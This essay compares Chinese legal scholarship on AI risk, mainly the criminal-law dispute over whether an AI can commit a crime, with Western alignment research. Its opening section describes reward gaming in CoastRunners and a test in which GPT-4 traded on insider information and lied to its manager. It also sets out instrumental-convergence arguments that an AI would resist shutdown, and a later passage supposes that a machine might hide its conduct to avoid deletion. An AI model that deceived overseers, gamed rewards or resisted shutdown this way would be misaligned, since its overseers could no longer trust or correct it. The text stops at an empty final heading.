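# AI Risk in Chinese Legal Scholarship and in Western Alignment Research

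## Two literatures and their basic terms

Since about 2017, Chinese legal scholars have discussed what the law should do about dangerous artificial intelligence (AI). Most of them ask who is responsible for harm, whether people can still control the system, and what the state may require of its makers. Meanwhile, researchers in the United States, Britain and a few other Western countries have built up alignment research, which is mostly a branch of computer science. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its designers or society intend, and these researchers want to know why a capable system might pursue something else. The two groups are trained in different fields, and they use some of the same words, above all "safety" and "control", to mean different things.

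### The alignment problem in examples

Engineers can rarely write down everything they want from a system, so they reward something they can measure. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They rewarded it for points, expecting that a program that scored well would also finish the course. Instead, the program steered its boat into a lagoon and went round in circles, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished, but on average the program scored about 20 per cent more than human players. This is a *misspecified objective*, meaning that the program learned to do what it was rewarded for, but the reward did not match what the researchers wanted.

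A system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with CoinRun, a simple platform game in which they rewarded a program for reaching a coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the program ran past it to the right-hand end, skilfully avoiding obstacles on the way. The goals "get the coin" and "go right" had fitted every training level equally well, and the program had learned the second, which the researchers did not intend. This is a problem for anyone who certifies systems by testing them, because the results can look perfect until conditions change.

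A system may also mislead the people who check it. In 2023 Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception, had OpenAI's GPT-4 play a stock trader at a fictional firm under pressure to make money. The model received an insider tip and had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. In many runs it traded on the tip and then, without being told to lie, gave its manager a different reason for the trade.

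The argument with the largest implications, called *instrumental convergence*, is that a system that plans has reason to stay switched on and to acquire money, computing power and access to other machines, because these are useful for almost any goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even without a fear of death or a wish to live. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes 2023 testimony in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave US senators a version of this argument, that an AI whose goal includes or implies maintaining its own agency has, in effect, a survival objective.

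The strength of the instrumental convergence argument depends on whether real systems pursue goals over long periods and with few limits. A robot whose task includes stopping on command has no reason to resist, but researchers disagree about whether training can reliably produce such a robot. Alignment researchers are a minority in their profession, and many AI specialists have never encountered the argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence.

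### How Chinese jurists work

Most Chinese legal writing on AI risk comes from three branches. Criminal lawyers ask whether an event is a crime and whom the state may punish. Administrative lawyers ask what the state may demand before anyone is hurt. For example, rules in force since August 2023 require companies to register generative AI models that can influence public opinion and to pass a security assessment before release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026) by Zhang, Kodama and colleagues. Scholars of jurisprudence (法理学) ask more abstract questions about what makes something a legal person or what it means to be responsible.

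Criminal lawyers in particular use the doctrinal method (法教义学), which Chinese scholars adopted from Germany. A doctrinal scholar accepts the statute in force as binding, fixes the meaning of its terms, arranges them into a consistent system and derives an answer to the case from that system. Suppose a driverless car kills a pedestrian. The scholar starts from the text on negligence, rather than from how the software works or which policy would save the most lives, and asks who had a duty to foresee this result and whether that person could have foreseen it. If nobody could, the scholar either reads an existing provision more broadly or concludes that the legislature must act. This method gives courts predictable answers, but it requires new technology to fit categories written for people and things.

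Those categories are quite exact for criminal responsibility. Under Article 18 of China's Criminal Law, a person with a mental illness who causes harm while unable to recognise or control his own conduct bears no responsibility if a formal assessment confirms his condition. Scholars derive the concept of capacity for criminal responsibility from this rule and from the age limits in Article 17 (generally sixteen, lower for the most serious offences). They divide it into recognition (辨认能力), the ability to understand what one is doing and its social meaning, and control (控制能力), the ability to decide whether to do it based on that understanding. An actor who entirely lacks either has no capacity for criminal responsibility.

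Capacity alone does not make a criminal. The actor must also have a guilty state of mind:

- Intent (Article 14) means knowing that one's conduct will harm society, and wanting or accepting that result.
- Negligence (Article 15) means failing to foresee a result one should have foreseen, or foreseeing it and too readily trusting that it would not happen.

Under Article 16, harm is not a crime if it results from causes that the actor could not foresee or resist. Companies and other organisations can also commit crimes under Article 30, but only where a statute provides for it.

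Scholars disagree about how to combine the elements of a crime. The older Chinese theory, of Soviet origin, lists four: the interest that the crime injures, the conduct and its harm, a qualified subject, and the state of mind. A crime needs all four, so an actor without capacity commits no crime. A newer theory, of German and Japanese origin, has three stages: whether the conduct matches the description of an offence, whether it is unlawful, and whether the actor deserves blame. Under this theory, conduct can be unlawful even if the actor can't be blamed for it, which leaves more room to describe what a machine did before deciding anything about its mind.

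In this doctrine, "control" means an actor's control over its own conduct, while in AI policy it means people's control over a system. The more a system decides for itself, the less people can control it and the more it resembles a possible offender. The strong AI theory, which holds that a future system with a will of its own could itself commit crimes, grows out of this tension.

Chinese criminal lawyers also had a theory of technological danger before AI became a topic. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued in *Risk Society* (1986) that industrial societies increasingly produce their own hazards, such as radiation and chemical pollution, which cross borders, cannot be calculated and have no single culprit. Lao Dongyan, a criminal law professor at Tsinghua University, brought the idea into Chinese criminal law in an influential 2007 article on the shift from punishing harm towards preventing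 it. The offence of drunk driving, in force since 2011, reflects that shift because a driver can be guilty without any accident. The same reasoning supports duties to test an AI system, report faults and keep a means of stopping it, even if no one has been injured. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with doctrinal scholars' demand for a definite act and a definite person to blame.

These professors' writing can reach policy. In Arcesati and Creemers's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University says that experts close to the Chinese state usually study a new technology's features, identify its benefits and risks, and prescribe what regulators should do. None of the documents Creemers examined came from a law faculty, but legal articles often take the same form and end in proposals for legislation. Some jurists also draft laws themselves, though these may not be adopted.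 Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that follows AI safety, reports in its newsletter *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* that a group at Nanjing University became the third to publish a model AI law.

### *Anquan*, controllability and translation

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the participants decided they needed a glossary from each side to know precisely what the other meant.

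*Anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), the Wuhan University computer scientist Zhao (2026) uses "safety" for harm that a system does to its surroundings and "security" for harm that the surroundings, especially attackers, do to the system. Zhao's example is a driverless car whose developers argue that they have a safeguard for every hazard they identified. An attacker who gets past the signature check on software updates could change how the car perceives its environment, which would invalidate the developers' argument. If the review documents call both problems *anquan* issues, reviewers may check only whether the list of hazards is complete and never request an analysis of possible attackers.

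Zhao offers this as an illustration and has not measured how often it happens. The proposed remedy is to use a separate word for security, *anbao* (安保), but only in academic and engineering writing. The Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law would keep *anquan* in their titles, so lawyers would keep using the ambiguous word even if engineers stopped.

*Anquan* also has a political meaning, the security of the state and of Communist Party rule. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), by Alex Colville, examines a Chinese standard for generative AI that requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it monthly and guard against 31 main *anquan* risks. Violations of "core socialist values" are first on the list. Ten of the 17 Chinese companies that signed a pledge on AI safety in December 2024 had contributed to the standard. Colville therefore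 thinks the agreement on catastrophic risk that Western observers saw in the pledge was largely imaginary. *Translation Snapshot*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise connects the national standards with the leadership's worry about output that the Party finds objectionable.

Colville is right about the priorities in the standard, but the conclusion goes too far if it means that *anquan* is only about censorship. Wasil and Durgin quote the 2024 requirements that preceded the standard. These include passages on subversion and national unity, but also a warning to providers about models able to deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves, which is a familiar concern in alignment research. *Anquan* therefore covers both censorship, which the translation "AI safety" hides, and self-copying models, which "AI security" hides. Ding, in the translation newsletter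 *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, prints both words with a slash.

Controllability (可控性) has a similar range of meanings. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, notes in DigiChina's *Forum* that "control" in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. International engineering standards use a much narrower concept. The specification in AI Standards Hub's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) covers whether people can observe the system's state, how control is transferred between parties and at what cost, and how to verify that the transfer works. A Chinese author who calls for "safe and controllable" AI might mean any of these.

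The opposite term, *shikong* (失控, "loss of control"), is also broader than its English counterpart. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), Li Qiang, a military law specialist (not the premier), explains that the word ordinarily can describe either a thing that no longer works as rules or people intend or the people who can no longer manage it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) quotes a Chinese government framework from the same year that applies the word to knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The danger there is that terrorists obtain information, and the AI need not disobey anyone for that to happen.

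### Lawyers and engineers, China and the West

Chinese legal scholars and Western alignment researchers differ in both country and profession. If a criminal law professor in Shanghai asks who is guilty and an engineer in San Francisco asks what the model has learned to pursue, the difference may have nothing to do with China, since a law professor in Munich would probably ask about guilt too. The comparison therefore needs legal scholars and alignment researchers from both China and the West.

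| Group | Typical question | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese jurists | Who answers for harm, and what may the state require? | Readings of statutes, draft laws |
| Chinese technical researchers | How dangerous is this model, and which safeguards work? | Tests, risk thresholds, training methods |
| Western jurists | Who is liable, and can legal rules guide what a system does? | Articles on liability and personhood, work on legal alignment |
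| Western alignment researchers | Why would a system pursue unintended goals, and how could anyone tell? | Experiments, tests for deception, theory |

Chinese and Western engineers often use similar terms. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Chinese universities, write about dangerous capabilities and about an AI that evades its creators, acquires resources and copies itself, all standard terms in Western alignment research. They describe a framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast report *Nathan Goes to China* cites a Concordia AI database in which the number of Chinese safety papers rises from a couple a month in 2023 to 50–60 a month by mid-2026.

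Companies seem to have different priorities from university researchers. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), notes from a large AI conference in Shanghai, Alvin Wang Graylin reports that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. These are impressions from conversations, but they are a reason not to treat university researchers as representative of the whole technical side.

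A difference between a Chinese jurist and a Western alignment researcher is easier to interpret when Western jurists and Chinese engineers are also considered. If Western jurists reason as the Chinese jurist does, profession is the more likely explanation. If they do not, but Chinese engineers do, it makes more sense to look at Chinese politics, institutions or language.

### What Chinese experts think about extreme risk

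A June 2025 Carnegie Endowment study traces Chinese concern about catastrophic AI risk to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Researchers have collected public statements and run surveys to find out how far this concern has spread, but each method has a serious weakness.

Wasil and Durgin collected statements from both countries. They searched in Chinese for "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, and then for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They prioritized officials and academics likely to advise them. In both countries they found concern about AI that improves itself explosively and about systems that escape human control. Fang Binxing, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist, wrote in 2020 that AI systems that harmed people to defend a "right to survive" would lead to disaster, a concern similar to Bengio's. Because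 Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledge such risks, their collection shows that the concern exists in both countries but not how common it is. None of the Chinese individuals they quote on safety is a jurist.

The same caution applies even more to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), in which MIRI, an American advocacy body, gathers Chinese statements that favour cooperation.

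Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* closely examines only three scientists, whom its author chose because they are vocal. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, yet his academy has produced little safety research. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, holds that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, and his laboratory publishes substantial safety work. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua said in 2022 that people had already lost control of neural networks while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that the technology is hard to control, not that it had rebelled, so this is again the wide sense of *shikong*.

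In a 2021 paper, Huang and six co-authors name "uncontrollability of consciousness" as a source of danger. "Consciousness" there seems to cover what English-speaking researchers would call situational awareness (a system's knowledge of its own circumstances) or scheming (the covert pursuit of its own aims), neither of which requires inner experience. A jurist who takes the word literally will look for a mind and may overlook the source of the danger.

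Logogram argues that such statements are probably not meant to impress foreigners, because most of them come from speeches given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and not publicized abroad. Some speakers may still want to appear farsighted.

Two surveys seem to contradict each other on whether AI threatens humanity's existence. Zeng and Sun's *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023) reports 1,032 valid responses from May to July 2021. Of these respondents, 68.41 per cent held that strong AI would pose an existential risk to humanity, as did 72.13 per cent of those with honours from Chinese AI and computing bodies. Yet 77.13 per cent of all respondents wanted strong AI developed. Corvino and Li's *Survey* (2024) covered 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University in April 2024. Only 17.32 per cent agreed that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and 63.71 per cent disagreed.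 Misaligned AI came last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

These surveys are poor evidence that fear collapsed in three years, because they put different questions to different groups. Zeng and Sun asked about strong AI, which they defined to include superintelligence, so their respondents were judging machines that already equal or surpass humans. Corvino and Li asked students how worried they were that machines with AI could eventually become a threat, and only half of those students expected AI ever to exceed human intelligence. Zeng and Sun distributed an open questionnaire through WeChat, and fewer than a third of their respondents worked in AI. Corvino and Li recruited through forums open only to students of the two universities and paid participants through WeChat accounts. They concede that fear of the authorities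 may have affected some answers, and they had to replace "transformative AI" with "frontier AI" because the English term has no literal Chinese equivalent.

The surveys contain almost no data on jurists. Scholars of the humanities and social sciences made up 5.33 per cent of Zeng and Sun's sample, about 55 people, and there is no separate figure for law. They were the group least in favour of developing strong AI, although 63.64 per cent supported it.

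Experts close to the government are also divided. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that July about losing control of self-improving AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank later acknowledged the danger but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term.

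### Cases and published texts

Legal arguments are better studied by close reading than by polling. On eight topics, a Chinese legal text has a reasonably close Western counterpart: whether an AI can commit a crime, which people are responsible for the harm it causes, legal personality, the scholars' drafts of an AI law, the definition of loss of control, value alignment as a legal principle, the objection to making risk the law's starting point, and a system's escape from a test. Together they cover criminal law, administrative law and jurisprudence. The selection favours authors who took a clear position and attracted replies, so it does not show what most Chinese law professors believe.

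Politics also affects what reaches print. According to Logogram, Chinese intellectuals have considerable room to comment until the leadership settles its view, and much less afterwards. An argument that disappears from the journals may have lost on its merits, or its supporters may have become more cautious about publishing. Journals also do not record the advice that professors give ministries in private, which may influence a rule more than anything those professors publish.

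## Can an AI commit a crime? The dispute over Liu Xianquan's theory

Liu Xianquan, a professor of criminal law at East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai, argues that a future AI could commit a crime and that the state should prepare to punish it. He set out the theory in a 2019 article, which appeared in Japanese in 2021 as *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷* ("Changes in Criminal Responsibility in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"). He accepts that no existing machine could commit a crime. Most of his Chinese critics agree with him on that point but dispute his view of future machines.

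### From cash machines to strong AI

In Liu Xianquan's account of the history of robotics, recognition and control gradually pass from people to machines. These are the two parts of capacity for criminal responsibility. As machines decide more for themselves, human will plays a smaller part in their conduct. Liu regards self-determination as the core of responsibility, so he concludes that responsibility must pass to a machine once it determines its own conduct. He divides this history into three stages.

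| Stage | Defining feature | "Human" share | Who answers for a crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robot | Follows a fixed program and cannot learn | 10–30% | The person who uses it |
| Weak AI | Learns from data, but acts within its design and instructions | 50–70% | Developers and users, if at fault |
| Strong AI | Decides and acts from its own consciousness and will | Over 90% | The system, alone or together with people |

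The percentages are Liu's estimates of how far each machine's functions resemble a person's, and he gives no method for measuring them.

Liu's example of an ordinary robot is the cash machine. If a thief uses a stolen card and the right password, Liu would convict him of fraud, because he deceives the checking function that people programmed into the machine. In the Xu Ting case of 2006, a man used his own card and password at a faulty machine and withdrew more than 170,000 yuan from an account that held about 170. Liu calls this theft, because the man exploited a breakdown and deceived nobody. He compares it to taking property from someone with a mental illness. The machine cannot be an offender in either case. If someone uses an ordinary robot as a weapon, its maker is no more guilty than the maker of a kitchen knife used the same way.

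Driverless cars and Go programs belong to the weak stage. They learn, but Liu holds that they only do what people designed or told them to do, so developers and users are responsible if they acted intentionally or negligently. If harm results from technical limits that nobody could have foreseen, he considers it an accident and nobody guilty.

Strong AI differs because it acts outside the program that people designed. Liu expects it to perceive facts through "electronic eyes" and "electronic ears", to judge its conduct by ethical and legal rules in its program, and to decide for itself whether to act. It would then have both recognition and control, and he thinks it would be wrong to treat it as a tool and punish only its designer or user. It would be solely liable if it acted alone, and the ordinary rules on joint crime would apply to both parties if it acted with a developer or user.

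The line between conduct inside and outside the program is hard to apply to systems that learn, because engineers write the training procedure and choose the data but do not write the resulting behaviour. In 2016, a program trained to play the game CoastRunners steered its boat in circles in a lagoon, which its designers had not intended but its training rewarded. If "the program" means the code, this system stayed inside it, and so would any other. If it means what the designers intended, the system went outside it, but nobody thinks it had a will. Leaving the program is therefore poor evidence of consciousness. Liu would need a separate test, and he does not propose one.

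### Penalties for a machine

Some scholars object that a machine has no life, liberty or property, so none of the penalties in Chinese law could apply to it. Liu Xianquan replies that legislators should first decide what is a crime and then find a suitable penalty. He cites corporate crime, which the Criminal Law of 1979 did not cover, partly because the law's main penalties could not apply to companies. Legislators later solved this problem by introducing fines for companies and penalties for the people responsible.

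For strong AI without a body, Liu proposes three penalties, depending on how serious the offence is. The state could delete the data that the system needed for its crime, which he compares to cutting off a murderer's hands. It could modify the program to restrict what the system can learn and bring it back within human control. For the most serious offences, it could delete the whole program, the equivalent of execution. A robot with a body could lose its freedom of movement for a time while technicians loaded ethical and legal rules into it. If this re-education failed, they would destroy it. Fines and the loss of political rights would become possible only if a later law gave machines property or political rights.

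The middle penalty, modification, has the odd consequence of turning the offender into weak AI. Liu says it would remove the system's independent recognition and control, the abilities that made it responsible.

### ChatGPT and the 2024 article

Liu Xianquan (2024) still classed ChatGPT and similar systems as weak AI in *生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成* ("The Development of Generative AI and the Formation of Capacity for Criminal Responsibility"). He used the same stages in September 2025, discussing generative AI under the weak stage in *人工智能时代公民隐私权的刑法保护* ("Criminal Law Protection of Citizens' Privacy Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence").

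In the 2024 article, Liu nevertheless brings generative AI closer to criminal responsibility. He argues that AI cannot be ruled out as a criminal merely because it is not human, has no life, has no human brain, or does not fit existing penalties. He then uses Kant's distinction between natural laws, which act on a being from outside, and moral laws, which a being gives itself. He suggests that generative AI may be subject to both, as people are, and presumes from this that it may have free will, the most essential condition for criminal responsibility.

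The four arguments remove reasons to exclude AI but give no reason to include it. The Kantian step is meant to supply one, but its premise and conclusion are both only possibilities. Liu could reply that the law also presumes free will in adults without proving it, but courts have long experience of how adults respond to rules and blame, and no similar experience with language models. Liu also calls ChatGPT weak AI, which by his definition has no will of its own, yet suggests that it may have free will. These claims are in some tension, though he may mean that the technology is developing toward free will.

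Maimaiti Wusiman (2024) is less cautious. In *ChatGPT等生成式人工智能的刑法规制* ("Criminal Law Regulation of Generative AI such as ChatGPT"), he argues that generative AI will inevitably become genuinely intelligent and that this could easily lead to crime. He thinks criminal lawyers who still see it as a tool are falling behind.

### Hallevy's three models

The Chinese debate also draws on Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli criminal lawyer who wrote about guilty machines before most of its participants. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, summarises his three models:

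- *Perpetrator-via-another*: the AI is an innocent agent, like a dog whose owner orders it to attack. The offender is the programmer or user who directed it.
- *Natural-probable-consequence*: the AI commits an offence that nobody ordered. Its programmers or users may be liable if they knew that such an offence was a natural and probable consequence of the program or of how they used it.
- *Direct liability*: the AI itself supplies both the criminal act and the guilty mind.

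The guilty mind is the difficult part of direct liability, but some offences do not require one. In many countries speeding is a strict liability offence, so the prosecutor has to prove only that it happened. On Kingston's reading of Hallevy, a court might therefore convict the program that was driving a speeding car. Hallevy also asks whether a malfunction could support a defence similar to insanity, and whether a virus could support one similar to coercion or intoxication.

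Liu's weak AI fits the models that hold people liable, and his strong AI fits direct liability. But he could not use Hallevy's easy case, crimes that require no guilty mind, because Chinese criminal law requires intent or negligence and has no general category of such crimes. A Chinese scholar who wants to hold an AI criminally liable must first show that it has a mind, which helps explain why consciousness takes up so much of the Chinese dispute.

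Both sides of the Chinese dispute have used Hallevy's work. Ye Liangfang, one of Liu Xianquan's critics, cites Hallevy's 2013 book *When Robots Kill* as a statement of the view that AI can be a criminal subject. Liu Yanhong, another critic, uses Hallevy's definition of intelligence to show how few machines meet it. Liu Xianquan argues mainly from Chinese law on companies and from a European Parliament proposal on the legal status of robots.

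Western and Japanese jurists have debated the same question. Nezu (2022), in *AI責任肯定論の動向* ("Trends in Theories Affirming AI Responsibility"), examines Hallevy, Cornelius, Gaede and Quarck, who all accept that AI can be criminally responsible. Nezu recalls that writers around 2014 treated machine guilt mostly as a thought experiment. The idea became harder to dismiss after deep learning spread and software in a 2015 contest recognised images correctly 95.1 per cent of the time, against 94.9 per cent for people. *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, an overview by Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024), also covers the criminal responsibility of robots themselves. Criminal lawyers in general therefore seem to ask whether a machine can be guilty, though China's requirement of a guilty mind affects the answer there.

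### Understanding and will

Ye Liangfang (2019), in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* ("Is Artificial Intelligence a Qualified Subject of Criminal Responsibility?"), first criticises his fellow opponents of Liu Xianquan's theory. They had said that AI has no will at present and left the future open. Ye argues that this did not answer Liu, because they were discussing weak AI and Liu was discussing strong AI. Ye, who teaches at Zhejiang University, offers what he calls a thorough denial. He defines strong AI as a machine equal to people in perception, thought, emotion and will, and argues that no such machine will ever exist.

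On cognition, Ye claims that AI performs well only in single domains. He attributes the victories of the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo to large amounts of data and brute calculation. People, by contrast, rely on common sense collected since infancy. A three-year-old who moves a toy block knows that its position changes but its colour, size and shape do not. Ye thinks that programmers would have to list every such fact for a machine, and that outside the laboratory the number of variables would soon overwhelm it.

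This was a reasonable description of most systems in 2019, but it no longer fits current ones. A single general-purpose model now writes software, translates, summarises contracts, explains jokes and interprets photographs without a separate list of rules for each task. It learned facts about blocks and cups from its training data. Ye had considered this route and thought it too narrow.

Newer critics rely less on how many things a machine can do. Zhen Hang (2024), in *人工智能刑法"主体性"否定* ("The Negation of the 'Subjectivity' of AI in Criminal Law"), argues that criminal law theory cannot settle the question without cognitive science and will otherwise keep repeating the same arguments. He divides cognition into five levels and holds that on the lowest two, the neural and the psychological, AI merely simulates what people do. That objection could still hold however many new abilities AI gains,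 but it raises the problem of how a court would tell a good simulation from the real thing.

Ye considers three ways in which engineers might produce consciousness: copying the brain, building a machine that learns from curiosity as a child does, and connecting a living brain to a computer. He rejects all three, arguing that consciousness develops as a person grows up and that a silicon machine has no childhood. But he also says that science knows very little about how consciousness arises, which undermines his conclusion, because nobody can rule out consciousness in silicon without knowing what produces it. This gap in knowledge is also a problem for Liu Xianquan, whose strong AI would be guilty only if it were conscious. A criminal court must be sure of guilt, so it could not convict while that question is unsettled.

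On the question of will, Ye also argues that a driverless car, however well it steers, does not move until someone starts it, so everything it does is an exercise of authority that people gave it. But someone can start a process without determining all that follows. OpenAI's researchers started the program that steered the boat, and its course surprised them.

Feng Wenjie and Li Yongsheng (2020), in *AI刑事责任主体否定论的法理与哲理证成* ("The Jurisprudential and Philosophical Proof of the Denial of AI as a Subject of Criminal Responsibility"), reject AI criminal responsibility on the basis of what a human being is. They too think that earlier critics failed to answer Liu's side on its own terms. They hold that man is the measure of all things, and that both weak and strong AI are mechanical products that run on electricity, remain under human control and exist to serve people's free and full development.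 They argue that anyone who thinks a machine could join people as a subject of criminal law must already have a mechanical idea of people.

This objection by Feng and Li rests on a value judgment, so no new model could refute it. Someone with different values need not accept it, however. Their statement that strong AI remains under human control is, by contrast, a prediction about machines, and they cannot establish it by appealing to human dignity or to the machine's need for electricity.

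### Pain, animals and companies

Punishing an AI might be pointless even if it understood its conduct. Ye relies on Jeremy Bentham and the German jurist Anselm von Feuerbach, who held that the threat of punishment works because people expect the punishment to cause them more pain than the crime gives them pleasure. An AI feels neither, so deleting its data would not frighten it or any other machine. Engineers can build systems that detect and imitate emotion, but Ye regards that as more calculation.

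Liu Yanhong, a law professor at Southeast University in Nanjing, adds in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A Critique of the Anti-Intellectual Turn in AI Legal Studies", 2019) that Liu Xianquan's penalties already exist as repairs. Service centres delete data, replace programs and scrap devices every day. They do this without first finding the device guilty, and they judge the work by whether the device functions afterwards. Liu Yanhong also says that an AI has less capacity for pain than an ant.

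Deterrence may not require fear. A system that plans ahead might avoid conduct that it predicts would lead to its deletion, because a deleted system achieves none of its goals. Russell's coffee robot has a similar reason to avoid being switched off. If deterrence can work this way, Ye is wrong that a penalty could never influence a machine without feelings. But this would hardly help Liu Xianquan, since the system would have as much reason to hide the conduct as to give it up.

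Supporters of machine guilt point out that courts have punished nonhumans before. European courts put animals on trial in more than two hundred recorded cases between the ninth and nineteenth centuries. In 1522 the rats of Autun in France were accused of eating the barley crop, and their lawyer saved them from conviction. Ye thinks that people of that time believed such trials achieved something, and that a modern court would be going backwards by imitating them.

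Companies are a better precedent, because modern Chinese law does punish them. Liu Xianquan argues that a strong AI would be more like a person than a company is, since a company exists only through its members while the AI would be an individual with its own will. Ye replies that the law punishes a company to influence the people behind it. Directors make the decisions and shareholders bear the fine, so a fine gives them a reason to manage the company better. No one is in that position behind an AI that no longer acts as its makers intended.

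Liu Renwen (2020), in *知的エージェントをめぐる刑事上のリスク及びその責任帰属* ("Criminal Risks concerning Intelligent Agents and the Attribution of Responsibility for Them"), quotes Liu Xianquan's reply to his critics, which is that companies have no life either and the law still treats them as criminal subjects. This answers the claim that only living things can be guilty, but not Ye's objection, which concerns the human decisions behind a company. Liu Renwen makes the same point as Ye and adds that a company keeps the proceeds of its crime, whereas an AI owns nothing. He also notes that other branches of law recognised companies before criminal law did. The civil-law status of AI is a separate dispute.

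### False questions and a "real problem"

Liu Yanhong's main target is much of the work on AI law that Chinese scholars produced after the government's 2017 plan for AI development, not just one theory. She calls this work "anti-intellectual" (反智化), meaning that it offends common sense. She complains that these scholars call anything automatic "AI". Some discuss the theft of money from cash machines as an AI problem, although China has had cash machines since 1987. Others cite a 2015 accident at a Volkswagen plant in Germany, where a robot crushed a worker. That robot ran an automatic routine and made no decisions, and Liu Yanhong asks whether a tractor that injures a farmer should count as AI too.

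Liu Yanhong's standard for real intelligence, taken from Hallevy, has five marks: communication, knowledge of itself, knowledge of the world, goal-driven behaviour and creativity. A cash machine fails it. Current AI models communicate, know a good deal about the world and, when people run them as agents, work towards goals over many steps, so the standard excludes much less than it did when she wrote. Whether they know themselves, by which she means self-awareness, remains in dispute.

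Liu Yanhong's clearest example of a false question is Sophia, a talking robot that Saudi Arabia made a citizen in 2017. Chinese jurists then began to ask whether dismantling it would be murder. Liu Yanhong considers the citizenship publicity, in a country where women could not yet legally drive alone. This criticism applies to Liu Xianquan, who cites Sophia as a foreign precedent while conceding that the robot has nothing like a will of its own. The complaint about cash machines applies to him only in part, because he treats them as ordinary robots but also calls them the "yesterday" of AI.

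The two Lius disagree most directly about precaution. Liu Xianquan asks whether jurists should believe Stephen Hawking, who warned that AI might end human civilisation, or company heads with products to sell, such as Baidu's Robin Li, who said AI could not threaten human safety. He thinks it is better to assume that strong AI will come. If it does not, jurists will have worried for nothing, but if it comes and the law is unprepared, it may be too late to regulate it. Liu Yanhong replies that by this reasoning jurists should also legislate for aliens, and that even the ablest emperors of ancient China could not have drafted a law on drunk driving.

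The comparison with aliens is weak, because people are spending large sums to build advanced AI. Liu Yanhong's stronger objection is that a being more intelligent than people, with a will of its own, would have no reason to accept rules that today's jurists wrote for it, and might instead consider what rules to write for people. This is a serious problem for Liu Xianquan, whose penalties would work only if the state could still catch, confine and delete the offender. But if people may later be too weak to restrain a system, they have more reason to act early by regulating the companies that build it. Liu Xianquan's argument for precaution supports such regulation at least as well as it supports a penal code for robots.

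Liu Renwen also rejects AI as a criminal subject, but he says that Liu Yanhong has gone from one extreme to the other and that the criminal risk from AI is a "real problem" (真の問題). He lists the Volkswagen accident, a Chinese case in which criminals used AI to defeat picture-based login checks and obtain personal data, and fatal crashes involving Tesla and Uber vehicles. In the Tesla crash, the system mistook the bright side of a lorry for part of the sky. He says that whether the risk exists is a separate question from whether penalties or other measures are the right response.

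That distinction is correct, but his examples show less than he suggests. They show that weak AI fails and that criminals misuse it, which Liu Yanhong does not deny. None involves a machine with a will, the case she calls imaginary.

Liu Renwen proposes replacing blame for AI systems with security measures (保安处分), which the state applies to prevent future danger and which do not require guilt. He argues that capacity is necessary but not sufficient for being a criminal subject, and that recognition in criminal law means understanding social rules as a member of society, which an AI does not do. He also asks why, if modifying a program makes it safe, its designers did not write it that way at the start. Under his proposal, if there were evidence that a particular system had seriously harmed people and would continue to do so, a judicial authority would take expert advice and order technicians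 to remove the danger.

The orders might be the same as Liu Xianquan's penalties, including deletion of the program, but the proposal is much easier to use because no court would have to decide whether the machine was conscious. It still works only if the harm is already apparent and people can still carry out the order.

Other scholars reject criminal liability for AI itself. Yu Chong of China University of Political Science and Law, in *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路* ("Approaches to the Criminal Law Evaluation of AI from the Perspective of Criminal Compliance"), calls some of the debate "science-fiction criminal law" and would examine only what developers did. Sun Jianwei (2026) writes in *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學* ("How Academic Law Journals Respond to Digital Law") that research on digital law still often faces the charge of anti-intellectualism.

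### Misalignment without a mind

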